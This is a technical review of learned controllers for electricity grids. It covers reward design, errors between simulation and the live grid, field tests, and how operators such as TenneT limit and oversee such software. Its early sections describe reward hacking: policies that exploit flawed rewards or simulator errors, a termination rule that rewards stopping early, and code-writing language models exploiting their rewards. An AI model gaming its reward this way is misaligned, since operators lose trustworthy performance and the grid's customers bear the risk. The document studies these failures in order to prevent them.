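There appears to be no published case of a learned controller exploiting its reward on a live grid, though few have been allowed to control one. There is no confirmed case from the competitions either. The closest is a 2019 entry that kept trying to improve its score and switched back and forth erratically when the grid was heavily loaded. Marot and colleagues suspect that it caused some of the overloads itself. But it was a rule-based program that tested actions in simulation, and it scored worse overall than the steadier learned controller they compared it with.

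Such behaviour is well documented outside power grids. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions. It distinguishes systems that exploit a flawed reward from those that break the intended constraints of their training environment. A grid controller could break those constraints by finding an action that works only because of an error in the simulator, and correcting the reward would not prevent this.

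The nearest practical example comes from heating and cooling in buildings. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a production system whose engineers tried training a valve controller in a simulator learned from recorded data. The policy moved into conditions that the recordings did not cover, where the simulator's predictions were unreliable. The remedies that worked all pulled the policy back towards recorded conditions, where the engineers did not need a simulator. They also found that they could not use the simulator to evaluate the results that mattered. The policy's score no longer reliably indicated how it would perform in the building, although this was a failure of the simulator rather than a clear case of reward hacking.

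A flawed reward may also cause no trouble until a stronger policy exploits it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine flawed rewards in simulated tasks and found that more capable policies often earned a higher reward while doing worse on the real objective. In a task where cars had to merge onto a motorway, smaller networks let a car merge, but larger ones stopped it because this raised the score. If the same pattern holds for grids, good results from a small network do not show that its reward is safe to use with a larger one.

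### Ranking limits above costs

The Jiangsu formula would rank states correctly if every state with a violation lost a further 101 points. The best state with a violation would then score just below −101, while the worst state within the limits scores −100. The penalty would still grow with the violation, so the policy could learn to reduce violations that it cannot yet eliminate. However, this fixes the ranking only for single states, so a policy might still accept a violation at one step in return for higher rewards later.

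A training episode can also end as soon as the controller breaks a limit. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this rule for hard limits and puts softer ones into the reward. The rule works only if the controller can earn more reward by continuing than by stopping. If each step's reward is minus the energy used, a policy can raise its total by breaking a limit early and avoiding the remaining penalties. The first L2RPN competition avoided this problem by awarding positive points for each step and zero for a scenario that ended in failure.

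A stricter approach removes unsafe actions before comparing the costs of the rest. DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane tried this on the cooling systems of two sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the controller sampled many actions and kept only those whose predicted effects stayed within the limits, with a margin for uncertainty. If none remained, the existing control system took over. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. These were live experiments, so they are better evidence than a simulation would be that a controller can save energy without weighing savings against the limits in a single score.

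Strictly ranking one goal above another can lead to neglect of the lower one. In the 2020 L2RPN competition, a program earned 80 points for completing a scenario and up to 20 more for cutting the cost of energy losses. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, report that nobody won any of those 20 points. The winning team had trained its policy only to survive as long as possible. The organisers were unsure whether the extra task was too hard or the incentive too small. For a grid operator, a controller that prevents blackouts but wastes some energy is still much better than one that saves energy but allows blackouts.

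### Keeping objectives separate

When a reward combines several objectives into one total, a higher total does not show which objective improved. In the simulated data centre in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024), a learned controller beat a rule-based one on a reward that combined temperature and energy use. It did so mainly through a large cut in energy use, so the higher total alone does not show that it kept temperatures closer to their target.

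The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends recording the real measures of success separately from the training reward. For a grid, these would include the number, size and duration of violations, the energy lost and the number of equipment movements. In *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), three controllers tested on operating data from the East China grid solved every frequency problem but left overloaded lines in 68, 86 and 16 cases, which a report on frequency alone would have missed.

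Recording objectives separately reveals a bad trade-off but doesn't prevent it. Constrained RL also keeps objectives separate during training, by setting a separate limit on violations. TenneT's GridOptions tool instead shows operators the objectives separately and leaves the choice to them.

### Testing the reward before training

Designers can test a reward before training a controller by listing pairs of outcomes they already know how to rank, scoring them with the actual reward code and checking whether the rankings match. Useful pairs compare a small violation with a small economic loss, or fall on either side of a threshold such as Jiangsu's 2%. Running the code also exposes mistakes in units, which can change a penalty by a factor of tens of thousands. Comparing a voltage of 1.08 p.u. with 1% higher losses takes a few minutes and would have revealed the problem in the Jiangsu formula.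 Neither Diao and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues describe such a test.

Some pairs should be whole sequences of actions, because the bonus for doing nothing and the incentive to stop just short of the Jiangsu target only become clear when designers add up rewards over several steps. Designers also need to include pairs that differ in something the reward does not measure. Comparing two outcomes with identical voltages, one with 17 transformers moved and one with two, would have shown that Shi and colleagues' first reward scored them equally.

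Such tests can find a wrong ranking, but they can't predict whether training will lead a policy to exploit it. For language models learning to write code, *SimHack* (2026) uses a few reference training runs to predict when exploiting the reward will become the dominant behaviour under other training settings. Its predictions were reasonably accurate, whereas the rate of exploitation at the start of training was not a reliable guide. The study did not cover grid control, where a similar method would first need recorded examples of policies exploiting a reward.

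### Asking operators to compare results

Designers may not know which costs they have left out of the reward, but control-room staff often do. Staff could compare two load flow results for the same situation, without seeing the scores, and choose the one they would accept. An operator who rejects a plan because it moves every transformer has identified a cost missing from the reward. The designers can then add that pair to their tests. This takes experienced operators' time, and they can judge only the effects that the display shows.

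A controller can also learn from demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. Van der Sar and colleagues describe inverse RL, which infers a reward from an expert's choices, and imitation learning, which copies the choices directly. But in the L2RPN controllers they review, the "expert" is usually a search program that picks the action that gives the lowest maximum line loading. A controller that copies it inherits the flaws of that measure. For example, the program would pick an action that leaves five lines at 120% of their ratings over one that leaves a single line at 121%.

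## What changes between the simulator and the live grid?

A controller with a sound reward and a working shield can still break a limit on a live grid, because no model matches the grid exactly. No one appears to have published a comparison of a learned controller's results in simulation and on a live grid. The evidence comes instead from simulations with errors deliberately added, investigations of real disturbances, and field tests of controllers that do not learn.

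### Sources of error

A network model stores an impedance for each line, which determines how much the voltage changes along that line. Suppose a substation holds 1.010 p.u. and the model predicts that solar power raises the voltage by 0.035 along a feeder, to 1.045 at the far end. If the true impedance is 20% higher, the rise is 0.042 and the voltage reaches 1.052, above a limit of 1.05. A shield that uses the same model would also miss the violation.

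An outdated network layout can cause larger errors. If a crew has taken one of three identical parallel lines out of service and nobody has updated the model, the other two carry 50% more power than the model predicts. A learned policy can make similar errors even when the control room's model is current, because the policy's training data may contain only the old layout.

Violations can also go unreported. In a Swiss distribution grid described in *Deployment of an Online Feedback Optimization Controller for Reactive Power Flow Optimization* (Ortmann, Rubin and colleagues, 2023), sensors send a new value only when it has changed by more than 1%, so a voltage last reported as 1.045 p.u. could be 1.055 without anyone in the control room seeing it. The state estimator relies on the network model, so errors in the model also affect the controller's inputs.

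Delay lets a violation last longer. In the Swiss grid, about four minutes passed between a new command and the inverters' response, while the standard that Ortmann and colleagues cite allows voltage violations for only one minute. They recommend that future controllers take measurements at least every ten seconds, though this will help only if commands also arrive faster. Delay can also cause overcorrection. A controller that acts every minute issues about four commands before it can measure the effect of the first, and if each adds to the correction, the total may be far too large.

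Equipment doesn't always carry out commands. The Swiss controller set the inverters' power factor, which fixes their reactive power relative to their active power. When the inverters were producing little power, their reactive power sometimes had the opposite sign from the one commanded, so a command meant to lower the voltage could raise it slightly. Older technical rules had required accurate tracking only above 5% of rated power.

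Load flow programs introduce errors of their own. They calculate the state the grid settles into, but equipment may disconnect within a fraction of a second, before the grid settles. Many also assume that the three phases, the separate conductors that carry alternating current, have equal voltages. If the phases are at 1.06, 1.00 and 0.94 p.u., the average is 1.00 even though two of them are outside a 0.95–1.05 band.

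A controller may face conditions that it never met in training or planning. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) let a learned controller plan switching actions for a simulated grid with 118 substations, then changed the wind without letting it revise the plan. The test was harsh in that respect, because a control room would revise its plan as the wind changed. In two cases, all wind output rose or fell by 10%. In the other two, it rose by 25% in one half of the grid and fell by 25% in the other. More than 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a few made it much worse, with "potentially disastrous" overloads.

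### The ISO New England study

Shi and colleagues most directly studied how a learned voltage controller performs under such differences. They used the 14-node and 200-node test grids as well as ISO New England's own model, which has about 21,000 nodes. In that model, they merged nodes joined only by circuit breakers and focused on about 1,200 nodes and 3,400 branches (lines and transformers).

| What changed | Grid | Reported result |
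|---|---|---|
| Impedance wrong by 8% or 20% on one line, or by up to 20% on all lines | 14 and 200 nodes | Near-best voltage control, some effect on losses |
| Loss of one of the ten most heavily loaded lines | 200 nodes | Controller adapted, no failure rate given |
| 20 selected outages of one or two components | ISO New England | Controller adapted, no failure rate given |
| 10 new outages of one or two components, in 5,000 scenarios | ISO New England | All violations cleared in one step |

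For the impedance tests, the team trained controllers on the faulty models and tested them on the correct one. This matches real use, where a utility trains on an imperfect model and then acts on the real grid. Each test used 10,000 training and 5,000 test episodes and was repeated with five random seeds. The team also varied demand and generation widely.

Shi and colleagues go too far in concluding that the results prove the controllers' "suitability for real-world power grid management". The "real" grid in the impedance tests was the same kind of simulation with the correct impedances, so it had no delays, faulty measurements or ignored commands. The team also ran these tests only on the two smaller grids, and never combined ISO New England's model with impedance errors.

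Random errors are also easier to cope with than consistent ones. If ten equal lines are connected in series and each impedance is independently wrong by up to 20% in either direction, the total is typically wrong by only about 4%, but if the records understate every impedance by 20%, the total is wrong by 20%. Even so, the result suggests that moderate, scattered impedance errors are not the main obstacle to learned voltage control, probably because the permitted voltage band is wide enough to absorb them.

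The outage results are harder to generalise. The 5,000 scenarios contain only ten new outages, which the team selected for variety and difficulty. That suits a stress test, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Even with ten randomly chosen outages, a controller that fails on one outage in ten would pass all of them about 35% of the time. A grid with 3,400 branches also has nearly 5.8 million possible pairs of outages. In the earlier test with 20 outages, a score of 500 meant that the outage itself had cleared the violation before the controller acted. The study does not report how many successes were of this kind.

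A high success rate on new cases can still be too low for a grid. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained a switching controller on a single, carefully chosen scenario for a 14-node grid. The controller then ran the grid successfully for a week in 965 of 1,000 other scenarios. But if a controller had a 3.5% chance of failing each week, independent of other weeks, it would have about an 84% chance of failing at least once in a year.

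### What the models missed at Odessa

Real disturbances have exposed errors that the impedance tests did not cover. On 9 May 2021, protection cleared a fault on the Texas grid normally, but several solar plants disconnected or cut their output. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) examines why nobody had foreseen this. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had models of the plants from their owners, but its standard tests did not show the disconnections, even though they included high voltage and sudden shifts in phase angle. The models appeared to leave out protection thresholds, time limits and logic that the manufacturers had built into the inverters.

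The type of simulation mattered too. NERC lists nine causes of solar plants disconnecting in this and earlier events, such as an inverter miscalculating the grid's frequency. The dynamic simulations that planners use most, with time steps of a quarter of a cycle, can accurately represent only one of the nine. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulations, which follow the electrical waveform in much finer steps, can represent eight. A load flow program has no time steps, so training a controller on one would not include these disconnections unless someone added them by hand.

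More detailed simulation software does not help if the plant's model is incomplete. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) models were available for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants, but ERCOT had received most of them before it tightened its requirements and had not validated them. ERCOT had not yet recreated the event plant by plant when NERC published its report. The evidence is therefore only that routine tests missed the problem, which is weaker than if a full reconstruction had failed to reproduce the event.

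The N-1 security check normally assumes that solar plants stay connected when a line fails. If the fault also disconnects several plants, the grid loses much more than one component, and an action that passed the check may leave other lines overloaded.

NERC (2025) counts ten large disturbances since 2016 in which solar plants and other inverter-based generators unexpectedly cut their output, as they did at Odessa. The reductions totaled nearly 15,000 MW. For 150 generating facilities, NERC also compared the settings that owners reported with the settings in the models. The table shows how often they matched.

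| Setting | Owner's model file | Model of the whole interconnected grid |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Low frequency at which the response starts | 42% | 35% |

Many owners struggled to find their own settings and relied on manufacturers or consultants, so some of these mismatches may be reporting errors. The same difficulty is a reason to doubt the models. A controller trained on them could greatly overestimate or underestimate how much a plant will support the frequency.

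With enough work, engineers can reproduce a real voltage oscillation in simulation. Thant's *Lessons Learned from Reproducing a Voltage Oscillation Event in High-IBR Area* describes an electromagnetic transient (EMT) model of one local grid and its inverters that did this. Representing the delay in the plants' meters was critical, but most simulators for training controllers leave such delays out.

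### Field tests of controllers that do not learn

The results from the next three controllers show which problems appear when any automatic voltage controller runs on real equipment. None of the three is learned, so the results are not evidence of how well a trained policy would perform.

Extremum seeking works without a network model. Each inverter raises and lowers its output slightly in a slow wave, and the controller checks whether the voltage moves closer to its target as the output rises or falls. It then shifts the average output in the direction that brings the voltage closer. In *Field Demonstration of Inverter-based Voltage Management using Extremum Seeking Control*, MacDonald, Baudette and colleagues describe 13 tests they ran on live feeders in Riverside, California, in 2020. The installed inverters accepted a new power command at most once every 30 seconds, much slower than the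 equipment in earlier laboratory tests, so each wave had to last ten minutes instead of less than one. The inverters' reactive power range was also too narrow to be useful, so the team controlled active power instead.

Two of the 13 tests failed, one because of a software bug. In the other, the voltage was below its target, so the controller should have raised solar output. It inferred the opposite and held output down throughout the test, even after the operator raised the target. MacDonald and colleagues found the wave in the power measurements but not in the voltage. They suspect background noise and a voltage that barely responded to power, possibly because demand was low during this test, the only one on a weekend. The mistake only wasted some solar energy, but if the voltage had been too high, the same mistake would have pushed it higher. The team judged success by whether the controller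 behaved as engineers expected, so the other 11 tests don't show that it can enforce a voltage limit.

The ProDROMOS project tested the same controller in the laboratory and in the field, so the two can be compared. The controller, an optimiser, simulates a feeder every minute with many possible inverter settings and picks the best for the next 15 minutes. In *State Estimation-Based Distributed Energy Resource Optimization for Distribution Voltage Regulation*, Darbali-Zamora, Johnson and colleagues (2021) first tested it with hardware in the loop, which means connecting real equipment to a simulated grid. A 3 kW household inverter, with its output scaled up, represented a 678 kW solar plant in Grafton, Massachusetts. The team then ran the controller on the plant itself.

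The laboratory test predicted the main field result well. In the laboratory, the controller narrowed the range of voltages slightly for the first 100 minutes and did little afterwards. On the live feeder, it kept the inverters close to a power factor of 1 and again changed little. The three phases had different voltages, and the plant's inverters couldn't adjust each phase separately.

The real feeder had too few sensors to estimate its state, so the team used a digital twin, a simulation that ran alongside the feeder. Johnson (2019), in *Distribution Voltage Regulation using DER Grid-Support Functions*, notes that the twin used pre-recorded demand. If demand had risen unexpectedly, the controller would not have detected the low voltages. The twin's solar output closely matched the plant's, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the team had set the twin to follow the plant.

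Other equipment on the feeder complicated the test. One voltage regulator raised the voltage when it measured a high current, to compensate for the voltage drop along the line. More solar output reduced that current, so the regulator lowered the voltage. Johnson recommends turning off this compensation so that only one controller regulates the voltage. About 90 minutes into the field test, the optimiser briefly called for much more reactive power, and the team could not find out why.

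In Johnson's simulations, the choice of feeder affected the results much more than the move from laboratory to field. The optimiser achieved 74% of the possible voltage improvement on another utility's feeder. On the Massachusetts feeder, it achieved only 0.2% when it controlled the one plant and 18% when it controlled all the solar inverters. Good results on one feeder are therefore weak evidence about how well a method will work on another. It is also hard to tell from field tests which method is best, because sunshine and the actions of other equipment differ from day to day.

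Online feedback optimisation, the method behind the Swiss controller, depends less on a model. It changes the inverters' settings a little, measures the result and repeats. It needs only a rough estimate of how much each setting affects the voltage, because later measurements reveal any error. The controller went live in December 2022 in a grid that supplies 100,000 people, where it runs 16 solar inverters around the clock. When the price of reactive power changed at noon, it moved to better settings over several steps, despite the delay and the inverters' poor tracking of their settings. However, Ortmann and colleagues report that the grid had no voltage violations, so they could not test whether the controller corrects them.

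*Experimental Validation of Feedback Optimization in Power Distribution Grids* (Ortmann, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier test of voltage limits on a real grid in a laboratory setting. The feedback controller kept the voltage within limits without an accurate grid model or measurements of every load, both of which a conventional optimiser needed to regulate the voltage properly.

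A learned policy may lack this kind of correction. If a generator does not carry out a command from a policy like Jiangsu's and the measurements stay the same, the policy repeats the same command. A feedback controller would keep adjusting its command until the voltage responds or the equipment reaches its limit. Designers could add such feedback to a learned controller, but they would need to keep the accumulated correction from causing an overshoot when the equipment responds again.

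### Retraining and varied training

Frequent retraining, such as the Jiangsu team's twice-weekly updates, keeps a policy current but adds work. The training itself can be quick, since Shi and colleagues trained controllers for their 200-node grid in about 25 minutes. Testing is the bigger burden, because two updates a week produce about 104 policies a year, and good results from one do not guarantee that the next is safe. Even on this schedule, if a line goes out just after an update, the policy may run for three days before it trains on the new layout.

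Retraining on new snapshots cannot correct a wrong impedance or a missing protection setting in the grid model. The load flow program still uses that model to calculate the result of every action, so the new policy learns from the same error. Engineers have to compare the program's predictions with measurements and correct the model before retraining.

Designers can also randomize outages, impedances, delays and measurement errors during training. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) describes training with a simulated opponent that disrupts the grid. Rewards were lower than without the opponent, but they varied much less across five training runs. The lower rewards partly reflect the harder conditions, so they do not show how much performance the policies would lose on an ordinary day. More consistent training also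 does not prove that a policy can handle a new kind of disturbance. Varied training covers only the problems designers think of, and a designer who trusted the Texas plants' models would have had no reason to include the Odessa disconnections.

### Testing before the controller acts

Hardware-in-the-loop tests can reveal slow or ignored commands before a controller reaches the grid. The ProDROMOS team moved from ordinary simulation to real-time simulation, then to hardware in the loop, and then to the live feeder. Johnson says these steps checked the communication links and built confidence in the controls. The hardware-in-the-loop tests require a laboratory with a real-time simulator and an amplifier that can reproduce the grid's voltage.

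Most of the grid in a hardware-in-the-loop test is still simulated. The ProDROMOS team had to shrink its feeder model to 15 nodes to run it in real time, and used one household inverter to represent a plant with 28 larger ones. The Riverside tests show why the choice of equipment matters. Earlier hardware-in-the-loop tests of extremum seeking had succeeded, but with inverters that responded much faster than those on the live feeders.

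In silent running, engineers feed live data to a controller and record its decisions without sending them to any equipment. The published Jiangsu results appear to come from silent running. It tests the controller against real measurement errors and missing data at no risk to customers, and engineers can compare its decisions with those of the operators on duty. However, a load flow program still has to calculate what each decision would have done, so silent running cannot reveal an inverter that fails to respond to commands.

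A trial also takes a long time to cover rare events. If a region has two severe storms a year on average, a three-month trial has about a 60% chance of including none. Engineers can replay recordings of past storms, but only if the recordings contain all the measurements the controller needs.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A controller can hand over to a fallback when its inputs differ too much from its training data. The simplest check compares each measurement with the range it covered in training. This check misses unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values, such as low demand with an unusual set of lines out of service. It can also cause many false alarms. If each of about 400 inputs, as in Jiangsu, independently had a 0.1% chance of falling outside its range, about a third of all snapshots would trigger an alarm. Real grid measurements tend to move together, so the rate would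 probably be lower, but engineers would still have to choose between frequent handovers and missed warnings.

Fuxjäger and colleagues suggest testing a proposed switching action against several possible forecasts before using it. This would catch some actions that help under the expected wind but cause severe overloads if the wind is different. But the testing multiplies the number of load flow calculations and may reject an action that would have worked under the wind that actually occurs.

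Neither check can detect a wrong impedance or an ignored command when the inputs look normal. To detect these, the controller has to compare the voltages it predicted with the voltages after it acts. The ProDROMOS state estimator had a related safeguard, a statistical test of whether the measurements agreed with the network model. But in the field test those measurements came from the digital twin, so the statistical test compared one simulation with another and could not have shown that both differed from the real feeder.

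## How do grid operators restrict what such a system may do?

Operators can also limit the harm from a bad decision by restricting which decisions the software may make and who carries them out. The best-documented example is GridOptions, which TenneT, the Dutch TSO, uses to look for topology actions that relieve congestion. It is an AI-based search tool that finds switching plans by calculating their effects, not an RL policy. Most of its restrictions would work equally well on a learned policy, because they concern the plans the software may propose and the person who decides.

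### How GridOptions narrows the choice

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the tool's first version. On the evening before each day of operation, TenneT's staff check whether the forecast flows will stay within limits, and they can wait about an hour for the tool's help. The tool covers a part of the 110 kV grid with little spare capacity and many new solar parks. It may reconfigure nine substations there, but it may not switch individual lines or change the output of power plants.

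In a substation, lines and transformers connect to metal conductors called busbars. A switch called a busbar coupler joins the busbars, and opening it splits the substation in two. GridOptions may propose at most three open couplers at a time. Each busbar in a split substation must keep at least two connections to the network. The tool discards any layout in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid.

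The limit on couplers makes the search much smaller. Suppose each of the nine substations had one coupler and ten ways to split. The limit would then cut the number of possible layouts from about 2.4 billion to about 88,000. It also keeps the grid close to the layout that operators prefer, in which every coupler is closed.

The full method has six steps:

1. A DC load flow calculates the line loadings for every permitted layout and every time step of the day, with the grid intact and after single failures.
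2. The tool keeps layouts that stay within the limits, favouring those that do so for many hours in a row.
3. It combines them into strategies, each of which sets the layout for every time step of the day.
4. It groups similar strategies and selects 20 to 30 that use different substations or make different trade-offs.
5. An AC load flow checks the selected strategies in PowerFactory, the commercial program that TenneT already uses in operation.
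6. An operator compares the results on a dashboard and decides what to do.

Step 3 has five objectives: to reduce line loading with the grid intact, to reduce it after a failure, to switch at few moments in the day, to open few couplers, and to make small changes from one layout to the next. The tool draws many random sets of weights for these objectives and finds the best strategies for each set. Operators can then see how each trade-off would affect the grid before they choose.

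The DC screen is fast enough to cover every permitted layout, but it is less accurate than the AC check. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a 2025 benchmark of such tools by Britain's system operator, reports a typical difference of 1–2% between the two, with errors of up to about 25%. A line that the DC screen puts at 95% of its rating would therefore usually be below 97%, but in a bad case it could be near 119%. The AC check catches such an overload if the strategy is among the 20 to 30 selected. It can't recover a good layout that the DC screen wrongly rejected, but the only result of that mistake is a missed opportunity.

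The operator still has to find some problems. The search ignores voltages and the angle difference across an open coupler, which can prevent staff from closing the coupler again. The dashboard marks switches that do not work remotely but does not exclude them. Viebahn and colleagues list fixes for all three as possible improvements. They also note that the forecasts behind each strategy are usually flawed, and suggest testing strategies afterwards against real-time data.

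### A fixed shortlist in the first deployment

TenneT used only part of the method daily, because the calculations took too long and new strategies every day would have overloaded the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can apply it. In the first deployment, operators therefore saw the same shortlist every day, and only the AC check and the dashboard ran daily, with the new forecasts. The search ran separately on past days, and the developers updated the shortlist about once a month after going through new strategies with the operators.

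This is a strong restriction, because the tool cannot propose a plan during operation that no operator has studied. However, the list may contain nothing suitable for an unusual day. A strategy on the list may also break a limit on a particular day, since the developers chose it using data from other days. The dashboard colours the hours when this happens yellow or red but, unlike a shield, does not block the strategy. In one published example, the default layout had overloads for many hours, and the alternative removed all but one.

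Viebahn and colleagues report that simple strategies, which involve few substations and few switching moments, can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. A line at 115% of its rating would drop to between 92 and about 104%, so the smaller reduction would not quite remove the overload. They don't say on how many days they observed such reductions. They also report a significant improvement over the strategies that operators often consider, but give no figures for it.

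Other operators do not let similar tools control equipment directly. NESO counted 13 TSOs in Europe, Asia and the United States with partly developed topology tools in operation. Usually a support team runs the simulations and advises the control room. None of the tools is integrated with the energy management system (EMS), so none can open a circuit breaker. NESO credits the most automated product with "automated execution" of 95% of topology actions, but without EMS integration, this probably refers to the calculation rather than the switching. The separation also means that many developers have to maintain their own copy of the grid model. If that copy falls behind the control room's, the tool may recommend a plan based on an outdated grid.

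### What the user study left out

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied how operators work with GridOptions. Two of the five researchers work at TenneT. All eight senior operators who use the tool took part individually in the control room.

Each operator worked through 11 small tasks. The average task success score was 90 out of 100, and nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. They scored an average of 69 out of 100 on a questionnaire about trust in AI tools. The operators had little experience with such tools and were neutral about relying on them, but thought AI could help in their work.

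The study also reports almost no workload and a usability score of 92. These figures come from only three operators, two of whom the researchers had picked for their excellent results in the tasks. They are weak evidence of how demanding the tool is for the other five operators, or for anyone on a stressful day.

The main gap in the tests is that the tool never gave a poor recommendation. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing it in future work. The task score therefore measures whether operators can use the dashboard, and an operator could score 100 and still approve a strategy that would overload a line.

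Operators sometimes skipped the last step, which is to open the drawing that shows exactly which switches will move, because they already knew what it would show. That is reasonable with a fixed shortlist, but if a monthly revision changed one switch in a familiar strategy, an operator working from memory might not notice.

Researchers could test this by planting faulty strategies among the good ones. With eight operators, they would need to plant quite a few. Even if each operator saw one faulty strategy and all eight noticed, the true miss rate could still be about three in ten.

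### The case for human approval, and over-reliance

The best argument for human approval is that operators have information the software lacks. A repair crew may be working in a substation that the tool proposes to split, or the operator of a neighbouring grid may have just called to ask for help. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues leave the final choice to the operator partly because some information may not have been available to the calculation. Approval also leaves the decision with the organisation responsible for grid security. In day-ahead planning, staff have an hour, so approval is easy to fit in. The case for approval is weaker when decisions come every few seconds, because a person could only approve them in bulk.

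Requiring a person to approve each recommendation protects the grid only if that person would notice a bad one. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is bad. An operator who checks each one and catches 90% of the bad ones lets through one bad recommendation per 1,000, while an operator who approves everything lets through ten. But the operator who approves everything is still right 99% of the time, so daily experience gives them little reason to start checking.

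Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which volunteers monitored a simulated flight. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which were always correct, contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better.

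Experience reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists a suggested classification for each image and told them that it came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Neither experiment involved grid operators, who work in teams and can test a proposal in a load flow program before acting. However, no published result shows that TenneT's eight operators are an exception.

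GridOptions reduces the temptation to click "accept" by showing several strategies with the evidence for and against each. Viebahn and colleagues argue that this makes operators less likely to rely on the tool too much or too little. This seems plausible, because an operator who must choose among options has to at least compare them. But all the strategies depend on the same grid model and forecast. If the model has a wrong impedance, every option has the same error, and comparing them will not reveal it.

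A cautious operator can also make a plan worse by accepting only part of it. NESO warns that the switching actions in an optimised set are meant to be carried out together, and that the calculated benefit does not show what would happen if operators carried out only some of them. For example, opening two of three recommended couplers may overload a line that the third would have relieved. Operators who want to change a plan therefore need a new load flow for the changed plan. The GridOptions dashboard did not offer this at first, though its developers list interactive load flow calculations as a possible extension.

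### Raising authority in stages

An operator can also start a system with little authority and give it more as evidence accumulates. A voltage controller might first run silently, then advise staff, then act on its own within a narrow range of set points, and finally use the full range. Swissgrid took such a step when it let its advisory balancing tool carry out its own recommendations.

Stiasny, Mirz and colleagues (2025), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Netzleittechnik*, a study for the German engineering association VDE, advise grid operators to begin with uses where an error would do little damage or where staff can easily check the output. They recommend that qualified staff keep the final decision even as the use of AI grows, and that these staff be trained to judge its recommendations. Day-ahead switching advice is easy to check, because staff can run each proposal through a load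 flow program before anyone operates a switch.

European research projects are preparing for AI systems with more authority than GridOptions has. AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on electricity grids, railways and air traffic control, distinguishes three levels: full human control, joint learning by people and AI, and full control by AI. By September 2025, the project had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. The measures cover workload and trust as well as technical performance, and the tests include programs that imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures. The tests run in simulators, including Grid2Op for the power grid. The CORDIS summary does not give the score a system would need to move to the next level, which is what a control room would most need to know.

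AINETUS continues this work as open-source software, with TenneT and the French TSO RTE among its contributors. LF Energy's *AINETUS* describes RL agents that recommend switching actions and generation changes during real-time operation, with an estimate of how certain each recommendation is. Under the project's plan, TSOs would validate the agents in Grid2Op before using them. The project is at the "sandbox" stage and does not yet provide evidence that advisory RL works in a control room.

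Collecting the evidence for a promotion takes time. If 300 independent recommendations in a row turn out to be good, the true share of bad ones is probably below 1%, but at one recommendation a day this takes about ten months. An operator's approval alone should not count as proof that a recommendation was good, since an operator who relies on the tool too much would also approve a bad one. A better test compares each recommendation with a choice the operator made before seeing it, or with a load flow calculated later from real measurements.

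Operators should also be able to reduce a system's authority. A new version of the policy, a major change in the network or a run of rejected recommendations is a good reason to return the system to the advisory stage until staff have tested it again.

### Other ways to restrict a controller

Grid operators can combine staged authority with several simpler restrictions. Each catches a different kind of error.

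| Restriction | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded set points | A command far outside the normal range | Permitted commands that break a limit in combination |
| Rate limit | A sudden large change | A slow drift in the wrong direction |
| Staged authority | Faults that appear during supervised use | Faults in conditions that the trial never met |
| Manual override | Bad behaviour that staff notice in time | Fast failures, and those the displays don't show |
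| Separate protection | Dangerous currents and voltages, whatever their cause | Smaller violations and the loss of N-1 security |
| Logs and audits | Repeated errors and careless approval | The first failure, which has already happened |

Bounded set points are the easiest of these restrictions to apply, but the Jiangsu controller's range was too wide to keep voltages within limits by itself. Designers can narrow such a range, though this also rules out some useful combinations of set points.

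A rate limit gives people time to react. Suppose a controller acts every five minutes and may move a set point by at most 0.005 p.u. each time. If a software fault makes it try to jump from 1.00 to 1.10 p.u., the change takes 20 moves, which gives staff more than an hour and a half to notice. The same limit also slows necessary corrections. If a node on PJM's 230 kV network were at 0.925 p.u. and its voltage followed the set point exactly, the controller would need five moves to bring it back to 0.95. The last would come 20 minutes after the first, but PJM allows 15. A rate limit must therefore account for the deadlines for correcting violations, perhaps by allowing faster moves towards the permitted range than away from it.

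Grid operators need to define what the equipment does when staff switch a controller off. It may keep the last command, return to a standard setting or follow a conventional program. Keeping the last command is simple, but it is a poor choice if that command caused the problem. Staff also need to practise taking over, because after a year in which the controller has made every routine decision, they may have less feeling for how the grid responds.

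Protective relays still work when the controller, the energy management system and the staff all fail, but they are a last resort. A controller that regularly triggers them is failing, even if every relay operates correctly.

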